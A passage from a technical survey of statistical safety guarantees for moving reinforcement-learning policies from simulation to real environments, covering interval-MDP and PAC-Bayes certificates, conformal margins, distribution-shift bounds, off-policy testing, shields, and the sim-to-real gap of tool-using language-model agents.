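Usually the designer can only run the policy in a test environment and record what happens. Schnitzer and colleagues obtain a certificate from such recordings in five steps:

1. Sample 600 environments and split them into a training set and a verification set of 300 each.
2. Train a policy on the training set.
3. Record runs in each verification environment and use them to build an interval MDP, which gives a lower and an upper limit for every transition probability.
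4. Calculate the policy's worst value within those limits, using the robust Bellman update.
5. Take the lowest of the 300 results as the guarantee and bound its violation risk.

The intervals come from counting outcomes. Suppose the robot takes the short route 10,000 times in one building and slips 100 times. At the 99.99% confidence level that Schnitzer and colleagues use for each environment, the slip probability is between about 0.7% and 1.5%. The short route is therefore worth at least 8.35 in that building, with a best estimate of 8.9.

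A model with more transitions has wider intervals, because the permitted error of 0.01% must cover all of them. Pooling the counts of transitions that depend on the same parameter narrows the intervals. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) moves the statistical uncertainty from the transitions to the parameters they depend on. This reduced the number of runs needed to certify a given performance by up to a factor of ten.

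The last step has to allow for wrong intervals. The probability that all 300 lower bounds are right may be as low as $0.9999^{300}\approx97\%$, which is too low for a certificate with 99% confidence. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore require only $K$ of the $N$ bounds to be right, and treat the other $N-K$ as discarded worst cases. They find $\varepsilon$ by solving the earlier equation for discarded cases with $k=N-K$, after subtracting from $\eta$ the probability that fewer than $K$ bounds are right.

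The main benchmark is a simulated drone that has to reach a target zone without hitting obstacles. Fifteen parameters determine how likely it is to drift off course at different points. The certificate guaranteed a success probability of 0.7100, and the true lowest value in the sampled environments was 0.7110. Schnitzer and colleagues then measured the violation risk in 1,000 new environments, with and without discarding the worst verification results:

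| Worst cases discarded | Bound on violation risk | Observed violation risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The gap between 2.7% and 0.3% is partly unavoidable. On average, a new environment scores below the lowest of 300 sampled environments with probability 1/301, or about 0.3%, but the bound must also hold for unlucky samples.

The rest of the gap comes from the theorem. Suppose the designer also tested the new environment and calculated a lower bound on the policy's value there. If the true value is below the guarantee, then either this lower bound is also below the guarantee or it is wrong. The first case has a probability of at most 1.5%, with 99% confidence, by the argument for known environments. The second has a probability of at most 0.01%, so the violation risk is at most 1.53% if every environment gets the same amount of testing. The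 same argument gives about 4.3% with 5 discards and 6.6% with 10.

Not knowing the transition probabilities thus adds almost nothing to the risk bound, but it lowers the guaranteed value, and keeping that loss small takes many runs. The experiments used up to a million in each environment, or 300 million for the verification set, a number of runs that is practical only in simulation.

A certificate can be tight even when the policy is poor. The drone may still fail on 29% of flights in an environment where its guarantee holds. In a benchmark with a semi-autonomous vehicle, two training methods produced policies with guaranteed success probabilities of 0.7767 and 0.0002, and both guarantees were close to the true worst case.

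### Certificates without a model

Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, don't use the interval models. They run the policy repeatedly in each test environment and calculate a lower confidence bound on its average score. For instance, if the robot slips on 10 of 1,000 trips in a building, its slip probability there is below about 2.8% with 99.99% confidence. They then count how many of the lower bounds on the score fall below a threshold chosen in advance. The method doesn't need a list of states, so it also works for neural-network policies in continuous environments.

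The tests included simulated walking robots of varying mass and size, and a grid world where the agent crosses one of two slippery bridges. The certified probability of meeting the threshold never exceeded the probability measured over 10 million runs. In the grid world, the certificates were tighter than those from interval models built with the same number of runs. The difference was greater on a larger grid, where the interval method has to cover more transitions.

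The improvement comes from the scores for individual environments, because the formula that combines them is more conservative than the older one. If all 200 test environments clear the threshold, the formula gives a violation risk of at most about 7.2% with the confidence settings used in the experiments, compared with 2.3% from the simpler argument above.

Both kinds of certificate concern the policy's average score in a new environment. This suits a warehouse robot that may slip occasionally as long as it delivers enough over a month. If a single failure is unacceptable, the designer needs a guarantee about the next run. Each test run must then use a new environment, because runs in the same building share its floor and so are not independent samples.

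*Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (2026) approximates how a requirement depends on the environment's parameters with a polynomial, and uses the scenario approach to bound the share of environments where the approximation is badly wrong. However, the experiments use a version of the fit whose error margin has no such certificate.

### PAC-Bayes control

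Setting environments aside for verification leaves fewer for training. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) uses the same environments for both. Its guarantee covers a probability distribution over policies instead of a single policy, so the robot draws a policy at random before it acts.

The designer first chooses a distribution $P_0$ over policies, called the prior, without looking at the training environments. Training then produces another distribution $P$. If costs lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the $N$ training environments,

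$$C(P)\le\hat C(P)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

$C(P)$ is the expected cost in a new environment and $\hat C(P)$ is the average cost in the training environments. The KL term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $P$ from the prior, which measures how far training has moved the distribution. A policy tailored to the training environments may have a low training cost, but favouring it increases the KL term if the prior gave it little probability. Training minimises the whole right side, so it moves $P$ away from the prior only if the training cost falls by more than the rest of the right side rises.

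Suppose the prior gives 50 policies equal probability and training puts all the probability on one. The KL term is then $\ln 50\approx3.9$. With 100 environments, $\delta=0.01$ and a training cost of 5%, the bound is 5% + 24% = 29%. A tighter form of the theorem, which Majumdar and colleagues use for their final figures, gives 22%. Spreading the probability evenly over five good policies would reduce the KL term to 2.3.

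In the main experiment, a simulated vehicle with a depth sensor drives among 20 to 40 cylindrical obstacles. The cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Training chooses a distribution over 50 simple steering rules. The guarantees hold with 99% confidence.

| Training environments | Guaranteed success rate | Estimated true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 86.5% | 91.6% |
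| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

A fixed policy that collided in 9 of 100 separate test environments would also have a guaranteed success rate of about 82%. PAC-Bayes control guarantees this rate without separate test environments.

A policy's guarantee can weaken even as its true success rate rises. When Majumdar and colleagues replaced the 50 rules with a continuous range of rules, the true success rate with 100 environments rose to 92.5%, but the guaranteed rate fell to 77.6%. They also trained a neural network to grasp objects with a simulated arm, using 2,000 training objects. Its guaranteed success rate was 70.6%, and it succeeded on 82.0% of 1,000 new objects. The same network trained without the KL term succeeded on about 78%, so the term also improved the policy itself.

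They also trained a policy for a small drone in 1,000 simulated environments, with a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%. The real drone avoided the obstacles in 18 of 20 trials. This is encouraging, but 20 trials are too few to confirm the guarantee, because the true rate could be as low as 72% at 95% confidence. The theorem applies to new environments from the simulator, so it doesn't cover these trials. The real drone had no obstacle sensor, so a motion-capture system tracked the drone and the obstacles, and a computer calculated what a depth sensor would have measured.

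### Conformal prediction

To move safely among people, a robot needs a margin of error for its predictions of where they will go. Conformal prediction supplies one for any predictor. Suppose a designer records 99 scenes in a station hall and notes the largest prediction error in each. If the 95th smallest is 0.8 metres, the largest error in a new scene will be at most 0.8 metres with probability at least 95%, because the new scene's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. A planner that always keeps the robot at least 0.8 metres from the predicted positions therefore avoids collisions in at least 95% of scenes.

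That 95% is an average over possible sets of 99 recordings. For about one such set in 40, the margin covers fewer than 90% of new scenes. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) takes a larger error from the ranking, so that the margin is wide enough, with a stated confidence, for the recordings actually used. Even a margin with good coverage over all scenes may cover some kinds of scene poorly, for example if it is wider than needed at noon but too narrow at rush hour.

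The robot itself can make the recordings out of date. If it starts to drive more assertively, people move differently, and the old errors no longer represent the new ones. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) widens the margin after each policy update in proportion to the change in the policy. To set this margin, the designer has to know how strongly people react to a policy change.

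Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, address changes the robot can observe, such as denser traffic. They train a generative model on movements recorded under various conditions. During deployment, the robot measures the current traffic density, generates artificial movements for that density and calculates the margin from them. The method then widens the margin to allow for errors in the generative model. In a crowd simulator, this method led to fewer safety violations than a fixed margin calculated from the original recordings. The extra width was necessary even when the artificial data were close to the real data. The guarantee depends on an assumed limit on the generative model's error.

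*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) also widens its margins to allow for a limited shift. If the predicted motion could violate a safety rule within these wider margins, an override takes control from the trained policy. Another option is to give more weight to recordings that resemble the new conditions. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that these weights are hard to calculate in high-dimensional problems, which has limited the use of such methods.

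### Certificates that survive a shift

The distribution of simulated buildings may differ from that of real ones. If the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most $\rho$, the probability of any event differs by at most $\rho$. With $\rho=0.05$, a policy whose violation risk is 1.5% in simulated buildings therefore has a risk of at most 6.5% in real ones. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves the corresponding result for conformal prediction. But the total variation distance can be 1 even if every real floor is only slightly more slippery than a simulated one.

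Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, use the Wasserstein distance instead. Let $\mu$ be an upper limit on this distance, and choose any radius $R$. Then

$$\text{risk in the target distribution}\;\le\;\text{risk within radius }R+\frac{\mu}{R}.$$

The risk within radius $R$ is the probability that a randomly drawn source environment has a violation within distance $R$. The proof of the bound pairs source environments with target environments so that the average distance between them is $\mu$. At most a fraction $\mu/R$ of the pairs can then be more than $R$ apart.

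Suppose the paired buildings differ in slip probability by 0.001 on average, and the designer chooses $R=0.02$. At most 5% of real buildings differ from their simulated partners by more than 0.02. To cover the rest, the designer adds 0.02 to the slip probability of each of the 300 test buildings. If the short route's lowest value was 6.7, it drops to 4.5. This guarantees a value of 4.5 in the real buildings, with a violation risk of at most 1.5% + 5% = 6.5%. A larger $R$ would reduce the 5% but lower the guaranteed value further.

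The theorem of Campi and colleagues also covers decisions optimised on the same sample. They tested it by drawing 500 random points in a disc of radius 1, finding the smallest convex shape that contains them, and bounding the probability that a new point falls outside it. For shifts of size $\mu=0.001$, the bound was 20.9% at 99.9% confidence. Two deliberately harmful shifts of that size gave true risks of 7.2% and 11.8%. The bound was less than three times the true risk in both cases, though a disc is much simpler than a robot's environment. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) obtains a similar extra term for sets meant to contain a system's future path.

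Majumdar and colleagues extend their guarantee to any target distribution within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of the source. In their test, the obstacles' radii were on average 11 cm larger in the target than in the source. With 5,000 source environments, the guaranteed success rate in the target was 80.3%, while the true rate was about 91.8%. Training on 5,000 environments from the target distribution would have raised the guarantee to 89.0%. If the real world contains any kind of environment that the simulator never generates, the divergence is infinite and there is no guarantee.

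The researchers in these examples know the size of the shift because they chose both distributions. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) explains that data from a single ordinary environment cannot reveal the necessary radius. Learning it requires simulated tasks with known distributions, repeated environments, or a measurable substitute with controlled error. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues leave sim-to-real shift to future work. The next section covers methods that use target data, such as Sim-to-Lab-to-Real.

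### Is the sample representative?

Most experiments in this section draw the test environments and the new ones from the same generator, so they test the mathematics but not whether a real building resembles a random draw from the simulator. A sample of real environments can also be biased, for example if a drone's operator never flies it in strong wind.

The sampled environments also have to be independent. Three hundred rooms in three buildings are closer to 3 samples than to 300 if the floors in each building are alike. Campi and colleagues fitted a range for the wing's lift to 1,350 measurements from 12 NASA flights of a scale-model aircraft. The range missed 1.36% of other measurements from the same flights and 1.92% of measurements from four further flights, although all 16 flights were nominally identical. Both miss rates were within the original bound of 3.17%, but the higher rate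 on the further flights shows why measurements from a few flights are not a random sample of all flights.

Even with a perfect sample, a low average can hide a severe failure. Suppose one policy slips on 2% of trips in every building, while another never slips in 98% of buildings and slips on every trip in the rest. Both have the same average slip rate, so a PAC-Bayes bound on that average cannot distinguish them. A bound on the violation risk can distinguish them if the threshold is a slip rate of, say, 5%, but it doesn't limit how far a bad building's slip rate exceeds that threshold.

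A cost of 0 or 1 also does not distinguish a scuffed parcel from an injured person. Even with graded costs, such as 1 for an injury and 0.001 for a scuffed parcel, an average cost of 0.01 could mean ten scuffed parcels per run or an injury in 1% of runs. Injuries therefore need a separate limit. To certify with 99% confidence that at most one environment in a million leads to an injury, the designer would need about 4.6 million test environments with no injuries. A simulator might supply them, but a total variation distance of 0.001 between simulated and real environments would raise the bound to about one in a thousand.

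## Guarantees that use information from the target

Designers need data from the target to learn how much simulated buildings differ from real ones. Transfer that uses this data is no longer strictly zero-shot, but collecting the data doesn't require letting an untested policy act freely. An older, cautious policy can collect it, and a monitor can interrupt the new policy once it starts running.

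### Measuring the simulator's error

The single radius used in robust planning has to cover the worst case, even if the simulator is accurate at low speed and wrong only at high speed. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, instead measure an error limit that varies with the state $x$ and the control input $u$. They compare a simple model without noise to a more realistic, noisy system. For each coordinate $i$ of the state, the gap function $G_i$ must satisfy

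$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_w[\hat f_i(x,u,w)]-f_i(x,u)\,\big|\le G_i(x,u),$$

where $f$ is the next state in the simple model, $\hat f$ is the next state in the noisy system and $w$ is the noise.

The method needs paired data, in which both systems start from the same state and receive the same input:

1. Choose a grid of states so that every possible state is within a distance $\epsilon$ of a grid point.
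2. From each grid point, and with each possible input, run the model for one step and the noisy system for one step many times.
3. Subtract the model's prediction from the average outcome.
4. Fit the lowest function of a chosen form, such as a polynomial, that exceeds every measured difference by a margin.
5. Raise the function further to cover the states between grid points, using Lipschitz constants estimated from the data.

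The designer then builds a controller for the simple model that can handle any disturbance up to $G$.

The confidence statement comes from Chebyshev's inequality. If a single outcome has variance at most $v$, the average of $n$ outcomes differs from the true mean by more than $\delta$ with probability at most $v/(n\delta^2)$. For example, if noise gives the robot's next position a standard deviation of 2 cm, the average of 1,000 runs is within 1 cm of the true mean with probability at least 99.6%. To get the overall confidence, Sangeerth and colleagues add up the failure probabilities for all coordinates and subtract the sum from 1.

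They tested the method in the Gazebo simulator on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a goal past obstacles. A controller from their earlier work, whose gap function ignored noise, collided in 44 of 1,000 runs. The new controller never collided in 1,000 runs from the same starting point, and its stated confidence was 95.95%. In a second test, on a pendulum, the average path stayed within its limits, with a stated confidence of 93.8%.

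The 1,000 runs are better evidence than the stated confidence. Chebyshev's inequality covers one state and input at a time, but the controller relies on the gap function at every step. The proof does not show that all these bounds hold at once. The variances and margins printed for the TurtleBot also give a confidence of about 57% by the paper's own formulas, so some of the printed values must be wrong. Even a valid guarantee would cover only the average path. A robot whose average path clears an obstacle by 20 cm can still hit it if individual runs stray 30 cm from that average.

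The simple model doesn't have to be accurate, because the method measures the model's error. But Sangeerth and colleagues measured that error against Gazebo, which they assume is close to reality, and leave measurements on real robots to future work. The same procedure would be impractical on a physical robot because it would take more than two trillion one-step runs. Covering the TurtleBot's states at the stated spacing takes at least 4.9 million grid points, and each point requires 1,000 runs for each of 441 inputs.

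Earlier studies used hardware and a simpler measure of the gap. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) expresses the gap as a single number, adds that much uncertainty to the simulator and tests controllers there on random samples. It then demonstrated controllers on small wheeled robots and a four-legged robot, and all of them succeeded. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) found that the measured gap differs between environments, so a gap measured on a laboratory floor may be too small for a wet floor.

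### Testing a policy on another policy's recordings

To deploy one particular policy, a designer needs to know only its cost in the target, not the simulator's error everywhere. Tangri and Calliess's method, Dejavu, estimates this cost by scoring the new policy (the candidate) on recordings of the safe older policy (the baseline).

Suppose the baseline takes the short route on 20% of trips and the detour on 80%, while the candidate would take each on half. Each recorded short-route trip counts 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times, and each detour 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times. If 8 of 1,000 recorded trips ended in a slip, all on the short route, the candidate's slip rate can be estimated as 8 × 2.5 / 1,000 = 2% before it makes any trips.

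These factors are called importance weights. In a longer task, the weight at step $t$ is a product over all the actions so far:

$$\rho_t=\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the baseline and $\tilde\pi$ the candidate. The probability of a run also depends on the target's transition probabilities, but these are the same for both policies and cancel in the ratio. The estimate therefore needs no model of the target, and an inaccurate simulator cannot invalidate it.

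The products can become huge. If the candidate is 10% more likely than the baseline to take each of 100 recorded actions, the weight is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800, and a single run can dominate the estimate. Dejavu therefore caps the weights at $\rho_{\max}$, about 2.7 in the experiments, and gives each recorded run the score

$$X=\sum_{t<H}\gamma^t\min(\rho_t,\rho_{\max})\,c_t,$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and $H$ is the length of the recording. Whenever the cap takes effect, it can only lower the estimated cost, and a low estimate is the dangerous kind of error. The proof assumes that no weight exceeds the cap. To make this more likely, training penalises candidates that differ too much from the baseline.

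### A bound the designer can check at any time

Dejavu's bound stays valid however often the designer recalculates it. An ordinary 95% confidence bound is valid only if the number of runs is fixed in advance, so a designer who recalculates it after every batch and stops at the first good result will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

The bound works like a series of bets. Scale each run's score to a number $Y$ between 0 and 1, and imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the true average is below $m$. After run $n$ the capital is

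$$K_n=K_{n-1}\big(1+\lambda_n(m-Y_n)\big),$$

where the gambler chooses the stake $\lambda_n$ before seeing the run. If the true average is $m$ or more, the bets are at best fair, and the probability that the capital ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. So when it does reach $1/\alpha$, the designer can conclude with confidence $1-\alpha$ that the average is below $m$.

With a limit of 5% on slips, $\alpha=0.05$ and, for simplicity, weights of 1, the largest stake that Dejavu allows multiplies the capital by 1.026 after a trip without a slip and halves it after a slip. The capital reaches 20 after 116 trips without a slip, and each slip adds about 27 trips. Doubling the stake would cut the 116 trips to 59, the same number as in an ordinary test of fixed size, but a single slip would then reduce the capital to zero. Dejavu adjusts its stakes to the variation observed so far.

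The full procedure is a loop:

1. Train a candidate in simulation, starting from the baseline, and freeze it.
2. Score the baseline's existing recordings with the candidate's weights and calculate an upper bound $U$ on its cost.
3. Deploy the candidate if $U$, plus an allowance for costs after the recordings end, is within the limit.
4. Otherwise record more runs of the baseline and check again, until the candidate passes or the test reaches its data limit.
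5. If the candidate passes, it becomes the new baseline and starts a new set of recordings. If it fails, the old baseline stays, and the next candidate can use the existing recordings.

Because a candidate must not depend on the recordings that test it, the designer must not use one candidate's rejection to guide the training of the next. The method also drops candidates early if they look unlikely to pass. Wrongly dropping a candidate wastes it but does not make the robot less safe.

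### An error budget for unlimited updates

If every test had a 1% chance of passing an unsafe policy, the combined limit on the chance of error would reach 100% after 100 tests and guarantee nothing. Dejavu starts from a total budget $\alpha$ for the whole life of the system, 7.5% in the experiments. The initial baseline gets half of it, the next one a sixth, the next a twelfth, and so on. In general the shares are

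$$\frac{\alpha}{(i+1)(i+2)},\qquad i=0,1,2,\dots$$

which add up to $\alpha$. The method divides each baseline's share among the tests it might run, before collecting that baseline's recordings.

On their own, these shares would soon become so small that passing a test would take an impractical amount of data. Dejavu avoids this by carrying the allowance from a successful test over to the next baseline. If the candidate that passed was safe, its test made no harmful error, so the allowance is still unused. If it was unsafe, the lifetime guarantee has already failed, and further errors cannot make it fail again. If every test succeeds, the allowance per test settles near 4.8% instead of shrinking towards zero.

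The initial baseline is allowed a 2.5% probability of exceeding the cost limit. The probability that at least one deployed policy exceeds the limit, including the baseline, is at most 10%, however many updates follow.

### How Dejavu did in three benchmarks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks, repeating each 20 times. For each task, they trained in a deliberately optimistic simulator. In IcyLake, for instance, a move succeeded with probability 0.5 in the simulator but 0.3 to 0.4 in the target.

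| Task | What costs 1 per step | Cost limit | Average steps recorded in the target | Average weight after capping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity, a two-legged runner | Running faster than 3.21 m/s | 5 | 9.57 million | 0.80 |
| PointGoal, navigation | Entering a hazard | 8 | 8.65 million | 0.92 |
| IcyLake, a small grid | Standing on an icy tile | 1.4 | 0.80 million | 0.98 |

Dejavu met its lifetime guarantee in all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. One of these, high-confidence policy improvement (Thomas and colleagues, 2015), also tests candidates on a baseline's recordings, but its policies barely improved. Constrained policy optimisation, which trains directly in the target, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that broke the limit.

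SPiDR also stayed safe and used no target data in the reported runs. But Tangri and Calliess had first tuned its penalty by trying about four or five values, each in three target environments, and the data counts don't include these trials.

Dejavu needs a lot of data. For a robot that acts ten times a second, 9.57 million steps take about 11 days. The baseline collects this data during its normal work, so the drawback is mostly delay. In the running task, suppose a candidate's true cost is 3, below the limit of 5. By the paper's formula, it needs an average of at least 1,060 recorded runs to pass the first test, slightly more than the 1,024 that one test may add. The number is high partly because a run's score can reach 272 with capped weights, so the bound has to allow for rare runs with very high costs. A better simulator helps by producing candidates whose costs in the target are further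 below the limit.

The proof of the formal guarantee assumes that the weights never exceed the cap, but the last column of the table suggests that they did in all three tasks. Without a cap, the weights average exactly 1 at every step, so an average below 1, as in each task, shows how much weight the cap removed. If the average in the running task were 0.80 at every step, the test could underestimate a candidate's cost by up to 20, four times the limit. Adding 20 to the bound would restore the guarantee, but then no candidate could pass. The evidence for safety in these benchmarks is therefore the reassuring measured cost of the deployed policies rather than the theorem, though all three targets were simulations.

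If nobody knows whether the initial baseline is safe, the designer has to run it in the target to find out, a risk that Dejavu avoids only for later policies. Dejavu also penalizes differences from the baseline, so policies improve in small steps. The guarantee assumes independent runs in a target that stays the same. Recordings from a dry summer provide no evidence about the short route in a wet autumn, and the certificate does not detect the change of season. Tangri and Calliess leave changing targets to future work.

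### Shields

Dejavu limits a policy's average cost but does not intervene when the policy is about to do something dangerous. A shield checks each action before the robot takes it and substitutes a safer one if necessary.

With an exact model, a designer can compute the shield in advance. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for small grid worlds, including one where the agent crosses slippery ground beside lava. A program calculates the lowest achievable probability of ever touching the lava, and the shield uses a threshold on this risk to restrict the agent's actions. The guarantee depends on the model, so if the real ground is more slippery than modelled, the calculated risks are too low and the shield allows actions it should block. In another grid world, an adversary chases the agent. That shield is computed for the adversary's worst possible behaviour,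 so it doesn't require an accurate prediction of what the adversary will do.

A robot that navigates by camera has no such exact model. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) trains the shield along with the policy. It uses a performance policy that steers the robot toward the goal and a backup policy that only avoids obstacles. A safety value function determines which one is in control.

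The function starts from a safety margin $g(s)$, which is minus the distance to the nearest obstacle. It is −0.6 when the robot is 60 cm away and reaches zero on contact. The safety value of an action is

$$Q(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,g(s)+\gamma\max\Big\{g(s),\;\min_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state. During training, $\gamma$ rises from 0.8 towards 1. Near 1, $Q(s,a)$ is the highest margin the robot will reach if it takes action $a$ now and the safest actions from then on. At −0.08, for example, the robot cannot avoid coming within 8 cm of an obstacle. The backup policy takes over whenever the value exceeds a threshold, such as −0.10.

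Some earlier shields learned only from whether the robot collided, so they treated a 2 cm miss the same as a 2 metre miss. The safety value also learns from near misses. In five simulated settings, it reduced safety violations in testing by 26% to 54% compared with these earlier methods.

### From Sim to Lab to Real

Training has two stages. In the Sim stage, the robot learns both policies in rooms with randomly arranged furniture, where collisions do no harm. The performance policy also receives a random input that makes it take different paths, so training produces a distribution over policies. In the Lab stage, Hsu and colleagues adjust this distribution in 1,000 more realistic rooms with the shield on, and calculate a PAC-Bayes bound on its success in new rooms of the same kind.

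They then tested a four-legged robot in ten real indoor spaces, with three trials in each. Success means reaching the goal without a collision, and the guarantees hold with 99% confidence.

| Method | Guaranteed success | Success in new simulated rooms | Success in real rooms | Real trials without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield and PAC-Bayes training | 70.1% | 78.6% | 76.7% | 86.7% |
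| PAC-Bayes training without a shield | 29.7% | 36.6% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| Earlier shield, trained on collisions | None | 71.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The shield more than doubled the guaranteed success rate. It makes mistakes, and its decisions have no separate guarantee, but the PAC-Bayes bound covers the policies and the shield together. If the shield often fails in the Lab rooms, the bound is lower.

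The guarantee depends on the simulator because the Lab rooms were simulated too. Hsu and colleagues assume that real rooms come from the same distribution, and they chose real spaces similar to the simulated ones. The results agree with the bound, but even if the three trials in each room were independent, 26 collision-free trials out of 30 would be consistent with a true collision-free rate as low as 72% at 95% confidence. Running the Lab stage in real rooms would remove the dependence on the simulator, but it would take at least a few hundred rooms, which Hsu and colleagues consider realistic for large companies but not for university laboratories.

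The shield's threshold also has to suit the room. In one of the real rooms, the shield kept steering the robot away from the centre, and all three trials ended before the robot reached the goal. With a threshold of −0.05, the robot reached it. But in the simulated rooms, −0.05 gave a success rate of 67.8%, compared with 78.6% at −0.10 and 76.2% at −0.15. Some rooms were so tight that avoiding one obstacle sent the robot towards another.

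### Stopping in unfamiliar conditions

A shield needs a backup policy that can choose a safe action. In conditions unlike any in training, the safest action may be to stop or hand control to a person. The imitation policy of Goel and colleagues stops as soon as another policy that fits the same demonstrations would choose a different action.

The difficulty is choosing which policies to compare. A large family always contains some policy that fits the demonstrations but disagrees with the others almost immediately in a new environment, so comparing the whole family would stop the robot constantly. Goel and colleagues prove that comparing a small group of $K$ policies, which they call validators, is enough.

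Suppose we draw $K+1$ policies at random from the same distribution and call one the challenger and the others validators. By symmetry, the challenger disagrees with the robot's policy before any validator does with probability at most $1/(K+1)$, which is 5% with 19 validators. By the minimax theorem from game theory, there is a single way of drawing validators for which this bound holds whichever policy in the family is the challenger. The family includes the expert's own policy, so the robot almost always stops before it first departs from what the expert would do.

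The algorithm chooses the validators using recordings of the expert in the target, which don't have to include the expert's actions. For a self-driving car, dashcam videos from the new city might be enough, without any record of the steering. The family of policies has to contain one that closely matches the expert, but the simulator's dynamics may differ from the target's in any way. If even the best policy in the family departs from the expert on 1% of runs, the bounds on unnecessary stops and on added cost grow by about 10 percentage points, ignoring constants.

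The guarantee is that the policy rarely stops in the training environment and that, in the target, its cost before stopping is at most slightly higher than the expert's over the same steps. For a family of a million policies, 58,000 demonstrations and as many recordings from the target are enough to guarantee, at 95% confidence, that the policy stops in at most 6.7% of runs in the training environment and that its cost beyond the expert's in the target is at most about 28% of the largest possible total. Neither percentage depends on the length of the task, although the largest possible total does.

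This guarantee does not limit how often the policy stops in the target, so a policy that always stops there at the first step would meet it. It also does not cover what happens after a stop, which matters if a car stops in the middle of a motorway. Goel and colleagues therefore analyse a second version, in which the expert takes over after the stop and the comparison covers the whole run. If the policy had already steered the car into a position from which the expert could not recover, the outcome would count against the policy.

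The handover experiment used LunarLander, a simulated landing task, with 30 demonstrations in still air and 30 recordings in wind. With three validators and a suitable threshold, the policy almost never handed over in still air but often did in wind, which brought the cost below that of the policy acting alone. The validators were chosen with a faster heuristic that the theorems do not cover.

A policy trained on rewards has no expert to copy, so the theorems do not apply to it directly. The designer could use a safe older controller as the expert, but the theorems would then guarantee only performance close to that controller's.

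## Language-model agents trained in simulated tasks

A language model becomes an agent when a program lets it use tools, such as a search engine, a calendar or a command line, and returns the results to it. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning in artificial tasks, with prepared tools and automatic scoring, and then deploy them in live software. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, argue that this move from artificial tasks to live software poses the transfer problem roboticists already know, and that language-model researchers are rediscovering it under other names. Some remedies from robotics help these agents, but the guarantees carry over less well, so developers rely mainly on tests and written risk assessments to decide whether to release a model.

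### Tool use as a decision problem

Take an agent that books train tickets. The state includes what the user really wants, how the booking service works and whether it is running. The agent sees only part of this, so the problem is a POMDP. Liu and colleagues sort the possible differences between training and deployment into four gaps:

| Gap | In the ticket example | What changes in deployment | Remedy from robotics |
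|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | The request, the list of tools and their replies | Typing errors, other languages, faulty speech transcripts | Randomise the wording during training |
| Action | A call to one tool, with the date and station filled in | Several tools with the same or similar names | Check each call before it runs |
| Transition | What the booking service does with the call | Timeouts and partial failures | Randomise failures, or learn a correction from real data |
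| Reward | Whether the ticket is the right one | Fees and delays that training ignored | Add these costs, and reward recovery from errors |

Their "sim-to-real gap" is the generalisation gap from the robot example. Their paper is a research agenda, so it proposes remedies without proving any bounds.

### Measured drops

Their main example is language, for which they cite tests by Luo and colleagues (2026) in which users made requests in different languages but the tools expected English values. GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% in English to 28.5% in Chinese, and Qwen3-Next-80B's from 5.5% to 46.5%. The agents often understood the request and chose the right tool, but copied Chinese words into fields that required English. The errors don't simply reflect how well a model knows the language, because all five models made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese or Hindi, although far less Igbo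 text exists online.

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, tested a wider range of changes. They ran 21 models on 199 short tool-use tasks and on 3,522 altered versions, using 22 kinds of alteration based on software bug reports and published studies. Typing errors and rewording lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Extra tools with the same or similar names usually lowered it by 10 to 20 points, runtime errors by about 30, and misleading tool names and descriptions by about 40. Larger models were not consistently more robust. The largest open model had 32 billion parameters and the only closed one was OpenAI's o4-mini, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest agents of late 2026.

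The benchmark classifies misleading tool names and descriptions as "reward" changes because they concern a tool's advertised cost or speed. Strictly, they change what the agent reads but not which tool is correct. The largest drops therefore come from a change in observations, which a bound on changed dynamics does not cover.

In the runtime tests, the agent's first call always fails, and the score depends on its next attempt. The published results allow a comparison of three models before and after reinforcement learning on tool use:

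| Model | Training | Accuracy, unaltered tasks | Accuracy after a runtime error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Before | 57.3% | 36.8% |
| | On unaltered tasks | 70.4% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Before | 51.8% | 34.4% |
| | On unaltered tasks | 62.8% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Before | 60.8% | 37.1% |
| | On unaltered tasks | 63.8% | 32.3% |
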